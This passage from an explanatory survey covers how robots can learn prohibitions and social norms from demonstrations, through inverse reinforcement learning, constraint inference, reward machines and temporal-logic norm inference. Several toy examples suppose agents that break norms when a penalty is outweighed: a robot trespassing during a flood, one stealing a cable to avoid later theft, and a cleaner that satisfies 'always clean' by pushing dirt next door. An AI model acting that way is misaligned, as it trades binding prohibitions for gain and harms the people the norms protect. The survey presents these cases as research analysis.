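Here $r$ is the known goal reward, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, and $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$. The learner looks for the cost and weight that maximize the expert's advantage over the best competing policy. For example, a policy that earns more reward than the expert's by cutting through the garden should score lower than hers once the cost of trespassing is included.

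The proof depends on which cost functions the learner considers. If they include every rescaled version of each function, then $wc$ is already among them, and choosing $w$ separately adds nothing. The learner can search for one penalty to subtract from $r$, which is IRL with part of the reward known in advance. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that constraint inference "is simply an instance of IRL" if the rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the same features.

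Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay on one side of a line. Plain IRL collected about as much reward as the standard constraint method and broke the rules less often. A version with three technical improvements also collected significantly more reward. On the cheetah, both the improved version and the standard method ended with almost no violations, even when 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's trajectories contained one. Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that IRL is always better, because results varied a lot from run to run and the two methods used different algorithms to train their policies.

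This result counts against the claim that IRL can't learn prohibitions at all. But how the robot uses the penalty matters just as much as how it learns it. Hugessen and colleagues recommend carrying the penalty over to a new task as a constraint, adjusting its weight there until the robot complies. In the garden example, a robot that simply adds its learned penalty of 9 to the cost of crossing will trespass during the flood, while one that increases the weight until it stops trespassing will take the flooded road.

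*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares building a ban into the reward as a correction with inferring a separate constraint, both in theory and in experiments. The correction requires fewer samples, but in a new environment the corrected reward may fail to keep the policy safe. Transferring the constraint largely avoids this problem.

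Defenders of reward functions are right that IRL can find the forbidden places, but critics are right that a penalty is the wrong way to represent them. The ten walks are consistent with a garden that is forbidden and with one that only carries a high penalty. The designer settles which it is by telling the robot never to trespass, however much it would gain by doing so.

### Different goals, same ban

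A learner can find out more about a ban by observing people who have different goals but are all subject to it. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a friend in someone's kitchen. The owner expects the friend not to break any plates, whether the friend is making toast or cleaning the dishes. Their learner therefore looks for one constraint that explains what the people demonstrating the tasks passed up in every task.

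The main test is a maze with virtual walls. A simulated ant can walk through them but gets a penalty of 1 for every step it spends inside one. Expert ants travel from the left side to ten different goals on the right and never go through a wall. A learner that saw demonstrations for only one goal inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training a separate network for each goal and then averaging their answers, or taking the strictest answer, didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered approximately the right maze.

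Watching experts pursue varied goals corrects the learner's tendency to forbid whatever nobody did, because a place that is off the route to one goal is on the route to another. The variety needed depends on what the learner has to know. Kim and colleagues show that, to identify the constraint exactly, a learner may need as many expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, which is 20 for a shop with 5 states and 4 actions. Each expert must act optimally for her own goal, the constraint must reduce the reward each of them can get, and no expert's behavior can be a mixture of the others'.

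They consider this too demanding and prove a weaker guarantee. If new tasks come from the same source as the observed ones, a learner that has seen enough tasks can be nearly as safe as the experts on average. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. But a robot that is safe on average can still do something terrible in a rare task, so this guarantee falls short of a taboo.

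The method also assumes that the ban is the same for every task and that the learner knows the goal of each one. The first assumption fits a ban on breaking plates better than it fits many social norms, because a task can change what a person may do. A cashier may open the till, for example, but a customer may not. If everybody avoids a puddle on the way to ten different places, the learner will also wrongly add the puddle to its list of forbidden places, along with the garden.

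Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, drop the assumption that the learner knows the goals. Suppose one porter's usual routes cause an expected harm of 0 per delivery and another's cause 0.2, so both comply with the hospital's cap of 0.2. A robot that copies each of them half the time causes an expected harm of 0.1, so it also complies. Any mixture of compliant policies is compliant. A learner can therefore treat every mixture of the porters' policies as safe and everything else as unsafe, without knowing what the porters want or what the cap is.

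The drawback is caution, because the learner never does anything beyond what the demonstrators collectively did. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can't generalize meaningfully and may perform very badly on a new task.

Lindner and colleagues also prove that a single penalty shared by all the demonstrators may not exist, even when they all obey the same constraint. The two hospitals from the discussion of caps show why. In the smaller one, the porters' 40% policy is optimal only if the penalty is 12 per collision. In the larger one, where the shortcut is worth 10 more, the penalty has to be 32. A robot in the larger hospital would always take the shortcut and break the cap if the penalty were between 12 and 32. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the constraint a different weight in each task. In tests in grid worlds and a driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues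 found that their constraints kept behavior safe in new settings, while penalties learned by IRL often did not.

Other researchers try to infer the goal and the ban together. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits an expert's reward into a part for the task and a leftover part, which it treats as a soft constraint that should carry over to other tasks. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts a mixed group of demonstrators and infers both constraints they share and the weight each gives to several goals. This is closer to a real shop, where customers want different things. But the first method's leftover part includes whatever the task doesn't explain, so it would combine a customer's wish to support a local business with her conscience.

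### Walls, speed limits and robot arms

None of the constraint-inference tests described so far involved a moral norm.

| Work | What the learner knows beforehand | What the demonstrators avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | Goal and effects of actions | Squares, a move and a feature in a grid; an obstacle on the floor |
| Anwar and colleagues | Goal | Collecting points on one tile; the area far behind the start |
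| Kim and colleagues | Goal of each task | High speed; one side of a line; maze walls |
| Lindner and colleagues | Features that the constraint may depend on | Unsafe behavior in grids and simulated driving |
| Hugessen and colleagues | Goal | Mostly one side of a line |

Hugessen and colleagues used the benchmark from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which covers robot control and autonomous driving. The driving part limits speed and how closely a car may follow another, and these limits are the closest this work comes to a social norm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists driving, robot control and sports analytics as the field's applications.

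Recent work has been limited to physical safety. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) tries to reduce the number of demonstrations a learner needs by choosing which ones to request. The paper tests this method, which needs no examples of violations, on a simulated unicycle, a simulated drone with 12 state variables and a real robot arm with seven joints. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses Kim and colleagues' method to train a function that keeps a machine within safe states. Two 2026 papers, *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, also try to learn unknown limits from safe behavior.

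*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) found that these methods recover the set of states from which failure is inevitable, which is larger than the set of failures itself. For example, a learner that watches careful drivers will forbid approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop, as well as hitting one. The learned speed limit is useful for the same car, but it depends on the brakes. A limit learned from truck drivers would be needlessly strict for a car that stops sooner, and one learned from sports cars would be too lax for a truck, even though the norm against hitting people is the same for all of them.

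### Learning norms as rewards

Researchers trying to teach agents social norms have mostly used rewards. In *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019) used Pac-Man. Eating ghosts earns points, but Pac-Man avoids it in the demonstrations. The learner gets one policy by applying inverse reinforcement learning to these demonstrations and another by applying ordinary reinforcement learning to the game's score. A third component chooses which policy to follow at each step.

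Pac-Man suits this kind of learning because eating ghosts is tempting and the score shows how tempting, so a demonstrator who spares them gives good evidence of a rule. The system also reports which policy it is following, which partly provides the explanations that Arnold and colleagues asked for. An observer can see when Pac-Man spared a ghost because of the demonstrations rather than the score. But the system switches between the two policies to balance them, so it still trades sparing ghosts against points.

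In *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Multi-Objective Reward Learning*, Markus Peschl (2021) trained an agent on a simulated search-and-rescue task. The designer supplied the reward for the main goal, and the agent inferred a second reward for the norms from human demonstrations, without anyone choosing the features beforehand. The agent's policy was optimal for the main goal among policies that respected the norms. At least in a small grid world, this answers the objection that a learner can only find norms for which a designer has supplied a feature.

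A household robot should respect privacy when it enters a bathroom that someone may be using, but the same norm doesn't apply in the kitchen. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (2020), by Yue Guo, Katia Sycara and colleagues, presents a framework that gives each norm its own reward function and assumes that the expert decides which norms take priority in each context. Computation stays manageable as the number of norms grows, and the framework worked in two test scenarios. Malle and colleagues found that norms are mostly specific to a scene, which fits this framework better than it fits a single ban for all tasks. But the framework starts from a set of possible norms, so it is better suited to learning when a known norm such as privacy applies than to discovering new norms.

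These three systems learn a rule from people who follow it and keep it apart from the goal, which a reward learner would struggle to do according to the 2017 critique. All three use separate rewards for the norm and the task. But their norms are simple, and none of the tests used recordings of people following a moral norm in everyday life.

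## Norms that depend on what happened earlier

Some norms depend on what happened earlier, while others, such as whether someone may cross a garden, usually depend on present facts like who owns it and whether the owner minds. If a neighbor gave a woman one umbrella and lent her another for a week, both may hang in her hallway with nothing to show which one she promised to return. Consent can also depend on the past, because a patient who accepted help an hour ago and one who refused it may both be silent now. People who take turns also have to remember who went last.

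A reward for single steps can't account for earlier events unless the state records them, because the reward an agent can still earn in an MDP depends only on its current state. An act that is best after one history is therefore best after every other history that ends in the same state, so the agent can choose one best act for each state and ignore the past without losing any reward. When acts tie, a policy that uses the past can also be optimal, but it can't earn more than the best policy that ignores the past.

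ShopWorld avoids this problem because its state records whether the agent has bought the trinket. Its designers knew that payment would matter.

### Four operators

The critics write such norms in linear temporal logic (LTL). A designer chooses propositions, which are statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the customer has paid." LTL combines them with "and," "or," "not" and four operators about time. A formula is true or false of a whole infinite sequence of states.

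| Operator | Meaning | Everyday norm | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G$ (always) | Now and at every later step | Never steal | $G\,\neg\text{steal}$ |
| $F$ (eventually) | Now or at some later step | Return a borrowed book | $F\,\text{returned}$ |
| $X$ (next) | At the next step | Answer a greeting at once | $G(\text{greeted} \rightarrow X\,\text{answer})$ |
| $U$ (until) | One thing holds until another happens | Don't eat until everyone has food | $\neg\text{eat}\ U\ \text{served}$ |

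Here $F$ means "eventually", not "forbidden" as in the notation for simple norms. The "until" operator also requires the second event to happen, so the formula in the last row is false if one guest's food never comes, even if the others keep waiting.

With these operators, the shop's rule needs no record of payment in the state:

$$G\big(\text{pick up} \rightarrow (\neg\text{leave}\ U\ (\text{pay} \vee \text{put back}))\big)$$

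After picking something up, a customer may not leave until she has paid for it or put it back.

### A cashier with two lines

Arnold and colleagues illustrate the problem with an MDP of three states and two norms. They use abstract symbols, but a cashier who serves two lines in turn fits their example exactly. In $s_0$ she is serving someone from the left line, in $s_2$ someone from the right line, and in $s_1$ she is free and has to call the next customer. The norms are

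$$G\big(\text{left} \rightarrow X(\text{free} \wedge X\,\text{right})\big) \qquad G\big(\text{right} \rightarrow X(\text{free} \wedge X\,\neg\text{right})\big)$$

so she must call from the right after serving the left, and from the left after serving the right. The state $s_1$ is the same each time, but the right act alternates. Arnold and colleagues say that any policy with a fixed act in $s_1$ will break the norms 50% of the time, and that a policy that chooses at random will also fail half the time on average.

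A fixed act does much worse than that. If the cashier first serves someone from the left line and then always calls from the right, her first call is correct and every later one is wrong, because she has just served someone from the right. If she always calls from the left, every call is wrong. The 50% figure is correct only as a measure of how often her calls would match those of a cashier who alternates properly.

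Suppose instead that she calls from the right with probability $x$ each time. After the first call, the previous customer came from the right with probability $x$ and from the left with probability $1-x$, so she makes a mistake with probability

$$x^2 + (1-x)^2$$

The failure rate is 0.82 when $x$ is 0.9 and falls to its minimum of 0.5 when $x$ is 0.5. A policy without memory therefore fails half the time at best, and the critics understated their case.

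An IRL learner here would see a cashier who calls from each line equally often whenever she is free. If it assumes that people choose better acts more often, it will infer that the two calls are equally good. A robot that then chooses at random will be wrong on half its calls, and one that always picks the same line will be wrong on nearly all of them.

### A patient who gives and withdraws consent

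Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, ran an experiment on a more realistic norm. A robot looks after a patient who occasionally signals that he wants care or that he no longer wants it. The robot should give care exactly when his last signal was consent. At each step he consents with probability 0.1 and withdraws consent with probability 0.1, and his wishes don't change without a signal. The robot can give care or wait. The state records the current signal, if there is one, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, which makes six states. The norm is

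$$G\big((\text{consents} \rightarrow (X\,\text{cared}\ U\ \text{withdraws})) \wedge (\text{withdraws} \rightarrow (\neg X\,\text{cared}\ U\ \text{consents}))\big)$$

In each of 500 trials, a planner that had this formula demonstrated the right behavior in 30 trajectories of 30 steps each. A standard IRL algorithm inferred a reward from these trajectories, using one feature for each of the six states. A robot that followed the inferred policy then produced 30 trajectories of its own. In every trial, it did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of the steps.

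Kasenberg and colleagues attribute this problem to the Markov property. The right act depends on the last signal, which is no longer in the state once the signal ends. But any reward that IRL can infer has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

But the state also records the robot's last act, which is what the patient wants if the robot has obeyed the norm so far. A rule without any further memory therefore seems to be enough. The robot obeys the signal if there is one and otherwise repeats its last act. The paper doesn't consider this rule. The table compares it with the norm in all six states.

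| Last act | Signal now | Act the norm requires | Obey a signal, otherwise repeat | Advantage of care with a reward on states alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Consents | Care | Care | $D$ |
| Care | Withdraws | Wait | Wait | $D$ |
| Care | None | Care | Care | $D$ |
| Wait | Consents | Care | Care | $D$ |
| Wait | Withdraws | Wait | Wait | $D$ |
| Wait | None | Wait | Wait | $D$ |

The third column assumes that the patient has given at least one signal and that the robot has complied since then. Before the first signal the norm requires nothing, so the robot can't break it by following the rule. The robot can therefore behave correctly in this experiment without memory, so the Markov property doesn't explain why IRL failed.

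A likelier explanation is that the inferred reward depended only on the state. Whatever state the robot is in, giving care leads to a state in which its last act was care, waiting leads to one in which its last act was waiting, and the next signal is equally likely to be consent or withdrawal either way. Let $r_{c}$ and $r_{w}$ be the rewards of states that follow care and waiting, with a second subscript for the signal: 0 for none, + for consent and − for withdrawal. The advantage of care over waiting is then

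$$D = \gamma\left[0.8\,(r_{c,0} - r_{w,0}) + 0.1\,(r_{c,+} - r_{w,+}) + 0.1\,(r_{c,-} - r_{w,-})\right]$$

$D$ doesn't depend on the current state. If $D$ is positive, the best policy is to give care in all six states, even when the patient has just refused it. If $D$ is negative, the best policy is never to give care, and if $D$ is zero, all policies are equally good. So no choice of the six numbers can make the robot respond to a signal.

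The reported results fit this explanation. If the patient counts as not wanting care until he first consents, then over 30 steps a robot that always gives care would be wrong on about 58% of steps, and one that never does would be wrong on about 42%. In the more extreme trials, chance would move these figures by about ten points, which roughly gives the reported range. A robot that chose at random at every step would have been wrong on 45% to 55% of steps in nearly every trial.

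A reward that also depends on the act would avoid the problem. If the robot earns 1 for the act in the third column and 0 for the other act, its best policy is to follow the norm. Kasenberg and colleagues' definition of reward functions includes this one, but their six features rule it out, and they didn't test a learner with a feature for each combination of state and act. They also didn't run norm inference on this example, though they write that norm inference could find the formula in principle but would take a long time because the formula is complex.

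Their point about memory applies again if the state doesn't record the last act. There are then only three states, and in the state without a signal, the right act depends on what happened earlier. The patient gives no signal on 80% of steps, and in the long run he wants care on half of these. Any policy without memory will therefore be wrong on at least 40% of all steps, whatever reward the learner infers.

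In practice, a carer's last act will often be a poor record of consent. If she goes to fetch a towel, her last act no longer shows whether the patient agreed to a wash. The rule in the table also repeats mistakes. If the robot fails once to give care the patient wants, it will keep waiting until his next signal, so the mistake lasts five steps on average. A robot that recorded his wishes separately could correct itself at the next step.

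### Putting the past into the state

Kasenberg and colleagues accept that the designer could solve their example by adding the patient's current wishes to the state, but they argue that anyone who thinks IRL is sufficient for learning norms in general must make at least one of three assumptions.

One assumption is that designers can foresee every fact about the past that matters morally. A designer can expect promises, payments and earlier consent to matter without knowing the local norms about them, just as she can choose features for a reward without knowing their weights. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that knowing which facts will matter to a norm the robot hasn't learned yet is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm." But the designer's list of facts will be incomplete, and each fact she adds makes learning harder. Recording 20 true-or-false facts multiplies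 the number of states by about a million.

Another assumption is that the state can contain everything that might matter, which ultimately means the robot's entire history. The robot would then never be in the same state twice. In the consent experiment, each step has two possible acts and three possible signals, so there are $6^{30}$, or about $2 \times 10^{23}$, different histories of 30 steps. The demonstrations contain 900 steps in all, and the only fact that matters is what the patient currently wants. This is a strong objection to a learner that treats each history as a separate state, but a weaker one to neural networks, since language models respond sensibly to long texts that nobody has written before.

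The remaining assumption is that the learner can work out what to record. Kasenberg and colleagues say that norm inference does this. It builds a finite automaton from each candidate formula, with states that record as much of the past as the formula requires, and then plans over pairs of environment states and automaton states. They concede that other methods could learn a reward together with the memory it needs, perhaps using a recurrent neural network, but they doubt that people could interpret such a network well enough for ethical purposes. In 2017, Arnold and colleagues had suggested "moral splitting," which separates states that differ only in morally relevant history, and "moral grouping," which merges histories that are morally alike. They thought both would have to come from outside IRL.

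### Reward machines

Researchers have since developed this idea as reward machines, which are finite automata that produce rewards. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines a reward machine by a finite set $U$ of memory states, an initial state $u_0$, a rule $\delta_u$ that updates the memory whenever the environment changes, and a rule $\delta_r$ that gives the reward for each step, depending on the memory. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with only one memory state.

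The cashier example needs two memory states, "served the left line last" and "served the right line last." The machine gives her a reward of 1 for calling from the other line and 0 for calling from the same line again. The consent example also needs two, "wants care" and "doesn't want care." Each signal moves the machine to the matching memory state, where it stays until the opposite signal. The initial memory state can be "doesn't want care," a cautious default that the formula doesn't require.

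The learner then treats each pair $(s,u)$ of environment state and memory state as a single state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine's purpose as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again, so that standard algorithms work. The paper also notes that an ordinary reward machine can't represent random rewards. This would matter for a fine that depends on whether the shop catches a thief, unless the machine can detect "caught" as an event.

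*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that such a machine can represent any history-dependent reward with finitely many values, as long as episodes have a limited length. This does not fully answer the critics, because the machine in the proof has a separate memory state for every step of every possible trajectory. It therefore records the whole history, which Kasenberg and colleagues called intractable. A reward machine is useful only if a small one can represent the reward and someone can find it.

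Many methods for finding a reward machine need more information than an observer has. Xu and colleagues propose a learner that explores the environment and sees the rewards it earns. A robot that watches customers sees no rewards, and norms are supposed to make learning by trial unnecessary. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds reward machines from written descriptions of tasks, so somebody must already know the task.

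Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, came closer to what the critics said was missing from IRL. Their method uses an agent's behavior, without access to its rewards or memory. If the agent reaches the same state through two different histories but chooses its actions with different probabilities, the histories must have led to different memory states. For example, the cashier is free after serving either line, but which line she calls from next depends on which she just served, so she must be remembering something. The method turns each such pair of histories into a logical condition and searches for the smallest reward machine that meets all the conditions. Ordinary IRL can then find the rewards.

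Their method requires someone to specify which proposition is true in each state. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement, so the learner also works out which states the machine should treat alike. The paper proves that the learner needs to consider only histories of up to $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of memory states. For the cashier, with three environment states and at most two memory states, this is $3 \times 2^2 = 12$ steps.

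This undermines the claim that what to remember must be learned outside IRL, at least in the small grid worlds used as demonstrations. The method still requires a model of the environment and the probability that the agent chooses each action after each history. *FORM* (2025) reports that learning reward machines quickly becomes infeasible as the number of memory states or observable events grows.

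IRL is also ambiguous about memory, because several machines can explain the same behavior. In the consent experiment with all six states, a robot that never makes a mistake acts the same way whether it remembers the patient's wishes or repeats its last act. After the first signal, no two histories that end in the same state lead to different acts, so the smallest machine that fits has no memory. A demonstrator who sometimes forgets to give care and corrects herself at the next step would show that she remembers what the patient wants. So a learner might need to see people break a norm and recover to find out what they remember.

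### From formulas to rewards

A designer who already has a norm as an LTL formula might try to convert it into a reward so that a robot can use standard learning algorithms. Alur and colleagues show that discounting prevents this even for very simple formulas if the conversion must work for any transition probabilities. They require this because a learning algorithm doesn't know the probabilities in advance.

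Suppose someone has promised to return a book and has two options. She can give it to an acquaintance who will deliver it today but loses one book in five, or she can wait until she meets its owner, which has a 1% chance of happening each day. If the formula is $F\,\text{returned}$, waiting is better, because she will meet him sooner or later and the probability of success is 1 instead of 0.8. Now let the reward be 1 when the owner gets the book, with $\gamma = 0.9$ per day. Using the acquaintance is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth only

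$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 0.09$$

With $\gamma = 0.9999$, waiting is worth 0.99 and the reward agrees with the formula. But if the chance of meeting the owner is 1 in 100,000 per day, waiting is again worth about 0.09. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine can be right for all such probabilities, even with unlimited memory.

In this example the reward seems more sensible than the formula. Someone who keeps a book for 100 days in the hope of meeting its owner isn't taking her promise very seriously, but $F\,\text{returned}$ is true whether she returns it tomorrow or in 30 years.

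The same theorem applies to prohibitions, but the case is different. Suppose someone must never let a stranger get a neighbor's spare key. If the key is under the mat, a thief has a 0.1% chance of finding it each day. If it is in a locker, there is a single 5% chance that a thief gets it at the start. With a penalty of 1 for losing the key and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ per day, the expected penalty is about 0.01 for the mat and 0.05 for the locker. The mat therefore has the higher expected reward, although a thief is certain to find the key there eventually.

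Alur and colleagues also show that replacing the discounted total with the average reward per step over an endless future solves both cases. For a prohibition, the machine gives 1 at every step until the first breach and 0 forever after, so the long-run average equals the probability that the agent never breaks the norm. But a robot that has stolen once loses no more reward by stealing again. The formula $G\,\neg\text{steal}$ has the same problem, since one theft makes it false just as a hundred do. Kasenberg and colleagues avoid this with a violation cost that increases the longer an agent breaks a norm.

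Average rewards still fail for some other norms if the reward machine's only input is which propositions are true. An example is $G\,F\,\text{visit}$, a duty to keep visiting one's grandmother. Visiting once every ten years forever satisfies this formula as fully as visiting every week. Any reward machine of this kind must give frequent visits a higher average reward than no visits. Alur and colleagues prove that it will then sometimes give a higher average reward to frequent visits with a small risk of never visiting at all than to rare visits that are certain to continue.

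They left open whether a machine that also sees the environment's states and actions could do better. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that it can. It gives a general way to convert LTL formulas, and the somewhat larger class of ω-regular objectives, into reward machines with average rewards. It also proves that ordinary reward functions without memory can't express all of these goals, even when the designer knows every transition probability. One of its examples is visiting a petrol station exactly once, which has the same structure as the norm that each person votes once in an election.

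Even when the conversion is correct, the norm can be hard to follow in an unfamiliar environment. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) describe an agent with two buttons. Each press of one button opens the way to the goal with probability $p$, each press of the other opens the way to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which button is which. The chance that nothing has happened after $N$ presses is $(1-p)^N$, the same expression as for a learner waiting to see a theft. If $p$ is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that the agent has learned nothing after 1,000 presses and has to guess. To have at least a 95% chance of being right, it needs at least about 2,300 presses, or 230,000 if $p$ is 0.00001.

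Since the agent doesn't know $p$, no fixed number of presses is enough to guarantee a good policy. Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that the same is true of every LTL formula that can't be settled within a fixed number of steps, including "always avoid the trap" and "eventually reach the goal." In their tests, existing algorithms needed more samples as $p$ fell. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) reports that these guarantees still require some knowledge of the environment, such as its smallest transition probability. It lists only one earlier paper that proves convergence for LTL, even with unlimited experience.

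The difficulty disappears when a formula is settled within a fixed number of steps. Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that an agent can learn to satisfy any such formula, by turning it into an ordinary reward on a state that includes the necessary memory. Returning a book within two weeks and not stealing anything for the next ten years are both norms of this kind. Such formulas can be very long in LTL, because a rule that must hold for 100 steps needs 100 separate terms.

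## Learning norms as temporal-logic formulas

Norm inference learns a formula from behavior, whereas the methods for turning formulas into rewards all need one that somebody has already written. Given recorded trajectories and an MDP without a reward function, the learner searches for an LTL formula that the demonstrator seems to be trying to satisfy. The critics' own algorithm comes from Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They wanted a formula because it can describe norms about the past, people can read it, and a robot can plan with it in places where nobody has demonstrated anything.

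### Violation cost

A good formula is one that the demonstrator comes close to satisfying and an agent acting at random does not. "Customers either pay or don't pay" fits every record perfectly, but it fits random behavior just as well, so it explains nothing.

A formula is only true or false, so the learner needs a separate measure of how close a trajectory comes. "Always good" is false whether things go wrong once or every day. Kasenberg and Scheutz define the violation cost of a trajectory $\tau$ as the smallest discounted number of time steps that someone would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the formula $\varphi$:

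$$\text{Viol}_\varphi(\tau) = \min_{N:\ \tau \setminus N\ \text{satisfies}\ \varphi}\ \sum_{t \in N} \gamma^t$$

Here $N$ is the set of deleted steps and $\tau \setminus N$ is what remains. Suppose the formula is $G\,\text{good}$, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and things are bad only at steps 1 and 3. Both steps must be deleted, so the cost is $0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629$. If things are bad at every step, the cost reaches its maximum of 10.

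For a rule as simple as "never steal", minimizing violation cost is equivalent to maximizing a reward function that gives −1 in every bad state. So a robot with this rule would still steal a cable today to keep itself from stealing on each of the next two days.

Violation cost differs more from a reward function when the rule depends on history. Suppose a customer picks up a trinket at step 4, walks out with it at step 5 and never pays. Deleting step 4 would satisfy the shop's rule, which applies only to people who have picked something up. Deleting step 5 instead would not, because the rule also requires her to pay or put the trinket back at some point. Her violation cost is $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. It would be the same for a ring worth 500, and only 0.12 if she had picked up the trinket at step 20. The measure counts time steps, so it doesn't reflect how serious a breach is.

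### From a formula to a score

To score a candidate formula, the algorithm translates it into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite automaton that reads an infinite sequence of states. The sequence satisfies the formula if the automaton visits certain memory states infinitely often and certain others only finitely many times. For $G\,\text{good}$, two memory states are enough, one for "no breach so far" and one for "a breach has occurred."

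The algorithm then pairs each environment state $s$ with each memory state $q$, much as a reward machine does. It also adds a choice at every step. Either the automaton reads the new state as usual, or the step counts as deleted, which leaves the automaton where it was and costs 1. For an agent with policy $\pi$, the expected violation cost from the pair $(s,q)$ is

$$V(s,q) = \sum_a \pi(a|s,q) \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, \min\{\,1 + \gamma V(s',q),\ \gamma V(s',q')\,\}$$

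where $q'$ is the memory state that the automaton moves to when it reads $s'$. The minimum picks the cheaper of deleting the step and keeping it. Pairs from which the agent can no longer satisfy the formula get the maximum cost of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Without this, the cheapest choice would always be to delete nothing, and every formula would have a cost of zero.

Kasenberg and Scheutz calculate this cost for an agent that chooses every action at random and subtract it from the demonstrator's cost. The lower the result, the better the formula distinguishes the demonstrator from the random agent. The demonstrator's records end after a few steps, while LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, so the algorithm assumes that she acted randomly from then on. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that this is probably false, but assuming that she kept trying to satisfy the formula would make every candidate formula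 look better than it should.

A formula can also fit well just by being long and detailed, so the algorithm also counts its symbols ($G\,\text{good}$ has two). Kasenberg and Scheutz keep every formula that no other formula beats on both fit and length, and leave the designer to choose among them rather than fixing a trade-off in advance.

There are too many formulas to try them all, so Kasenberg and Scheutz used an evolutionary search. It starts with 100 formulas, swaps parts between them, changes some symbols at random, and keeps the better ones for the next round. After 50 rounds it has tried about 5,000 candidates. They ran this search 20 times in each of two small test environments and considered only formulas that begin with $G$.

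### Scoring states and scoring actions

People don't always achieve what they try to do. The first test environment, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. An agent that tries to reach the good state succeeds 1% of the time, and one that doesn't try always ends up in the bad state. The demonstrator's rule is $G\,\text{good}$, so it tries at every step. It reached the good state in only one of three ten-step trajectories.

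Kasenberg and Scheutz compared two ways of scoring this record. Scoring by states uses only what happened, so a record of nearly constant failure looks much the same whether or not the agent was trying. The search found the true formula in 2 of the 20 runs and settled on a formula that nothing can satisfy in the other 18.

Scoring by actions uses the demonstrator's actions and their expected results. The algorithm builds a policy that picks at random among the actions the demonstrator took in each situation it faced, and among all actions in every other situation. It then calculates this policy's expected violation cost. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start in the bad state, the expected cost is 9.91 for an agent that always tries and 9.955 for one that tries half the time. The difference is tiny, but it doesn't depend on whether the demonstrator was lucky.

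With this scoring, the search returned the true formula in all 20 runs. In five of them it also returned $G(\text{good} \vee X\,\text{good})$, which requires that at every step, things are good either then or at the next step. This rule scored about twice as well as the true one (−0.94 against −0.46) but has five symbols instead of two. A designer who cared more about fit than about length would have picked the wrong rule.

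The difference between the two scores matters for morality as well, because people judge each other partly by what they tried to do. If a man spends all day trying to phone his sick mother and never gets through, a learner that looks only at outcomes would treat him as someone who never calls her.

### The vacuum cleaner that never finished

The second environment, CleaningWorld, has 77 states. A robot vacuum cleaner starts with five units of dirt and a battery charge of three, and each unit of dirt it removes uses one unit of charge. Its rule is

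$$G\big((X\,\text{vacuum})\ U\ \text{room clean}\big)$$

so it should keep vacuuming until the room is clean. In the ten recorded steps, it removes two units of dirt, recharges, removes two more and recharges again. Nothing in this environment happens by chance, so all three recorded trajectories are identical.

The search never recovered the robot's rule. In all 20 runs, with both kinds of scoring, it returned "the room is always clean" and "the room will always be clean again at some point." The second rule is shorter than the true one, with three symbols instead of five, and it scored slightly better. The robot broke the first rule at every recorded step, and one unit of dirt remained when the records ended. That rule could still score well because the robot was getting closer to keeping it than a random agent would.

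Kasenberg and Scheutz say that the simpler formulas are arguably better descriptions, because a robot that followed them would do exactly the same things. This is true in CleaningWorld, but in a house where the robot could also push the dirt under the neighbor's door, "the room is always clean" would allow that, while the original rule would require it to vacuum. Similarly, a learner that watched customers buy trinkets could settle on "eventually own the trinket," which is shorter than the rule about paying but would also be satisfied by theft. Preferring short formulas favors rules about results over rules about how to achieve them, and many moral norms govern how people achieve results.

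Kasenberg and Scheutz also concede that a reward function could represent the rule in both environments and that IRL would probably find it faster. They meant the tests to show that norm inference can work, not that it works better than IRL.

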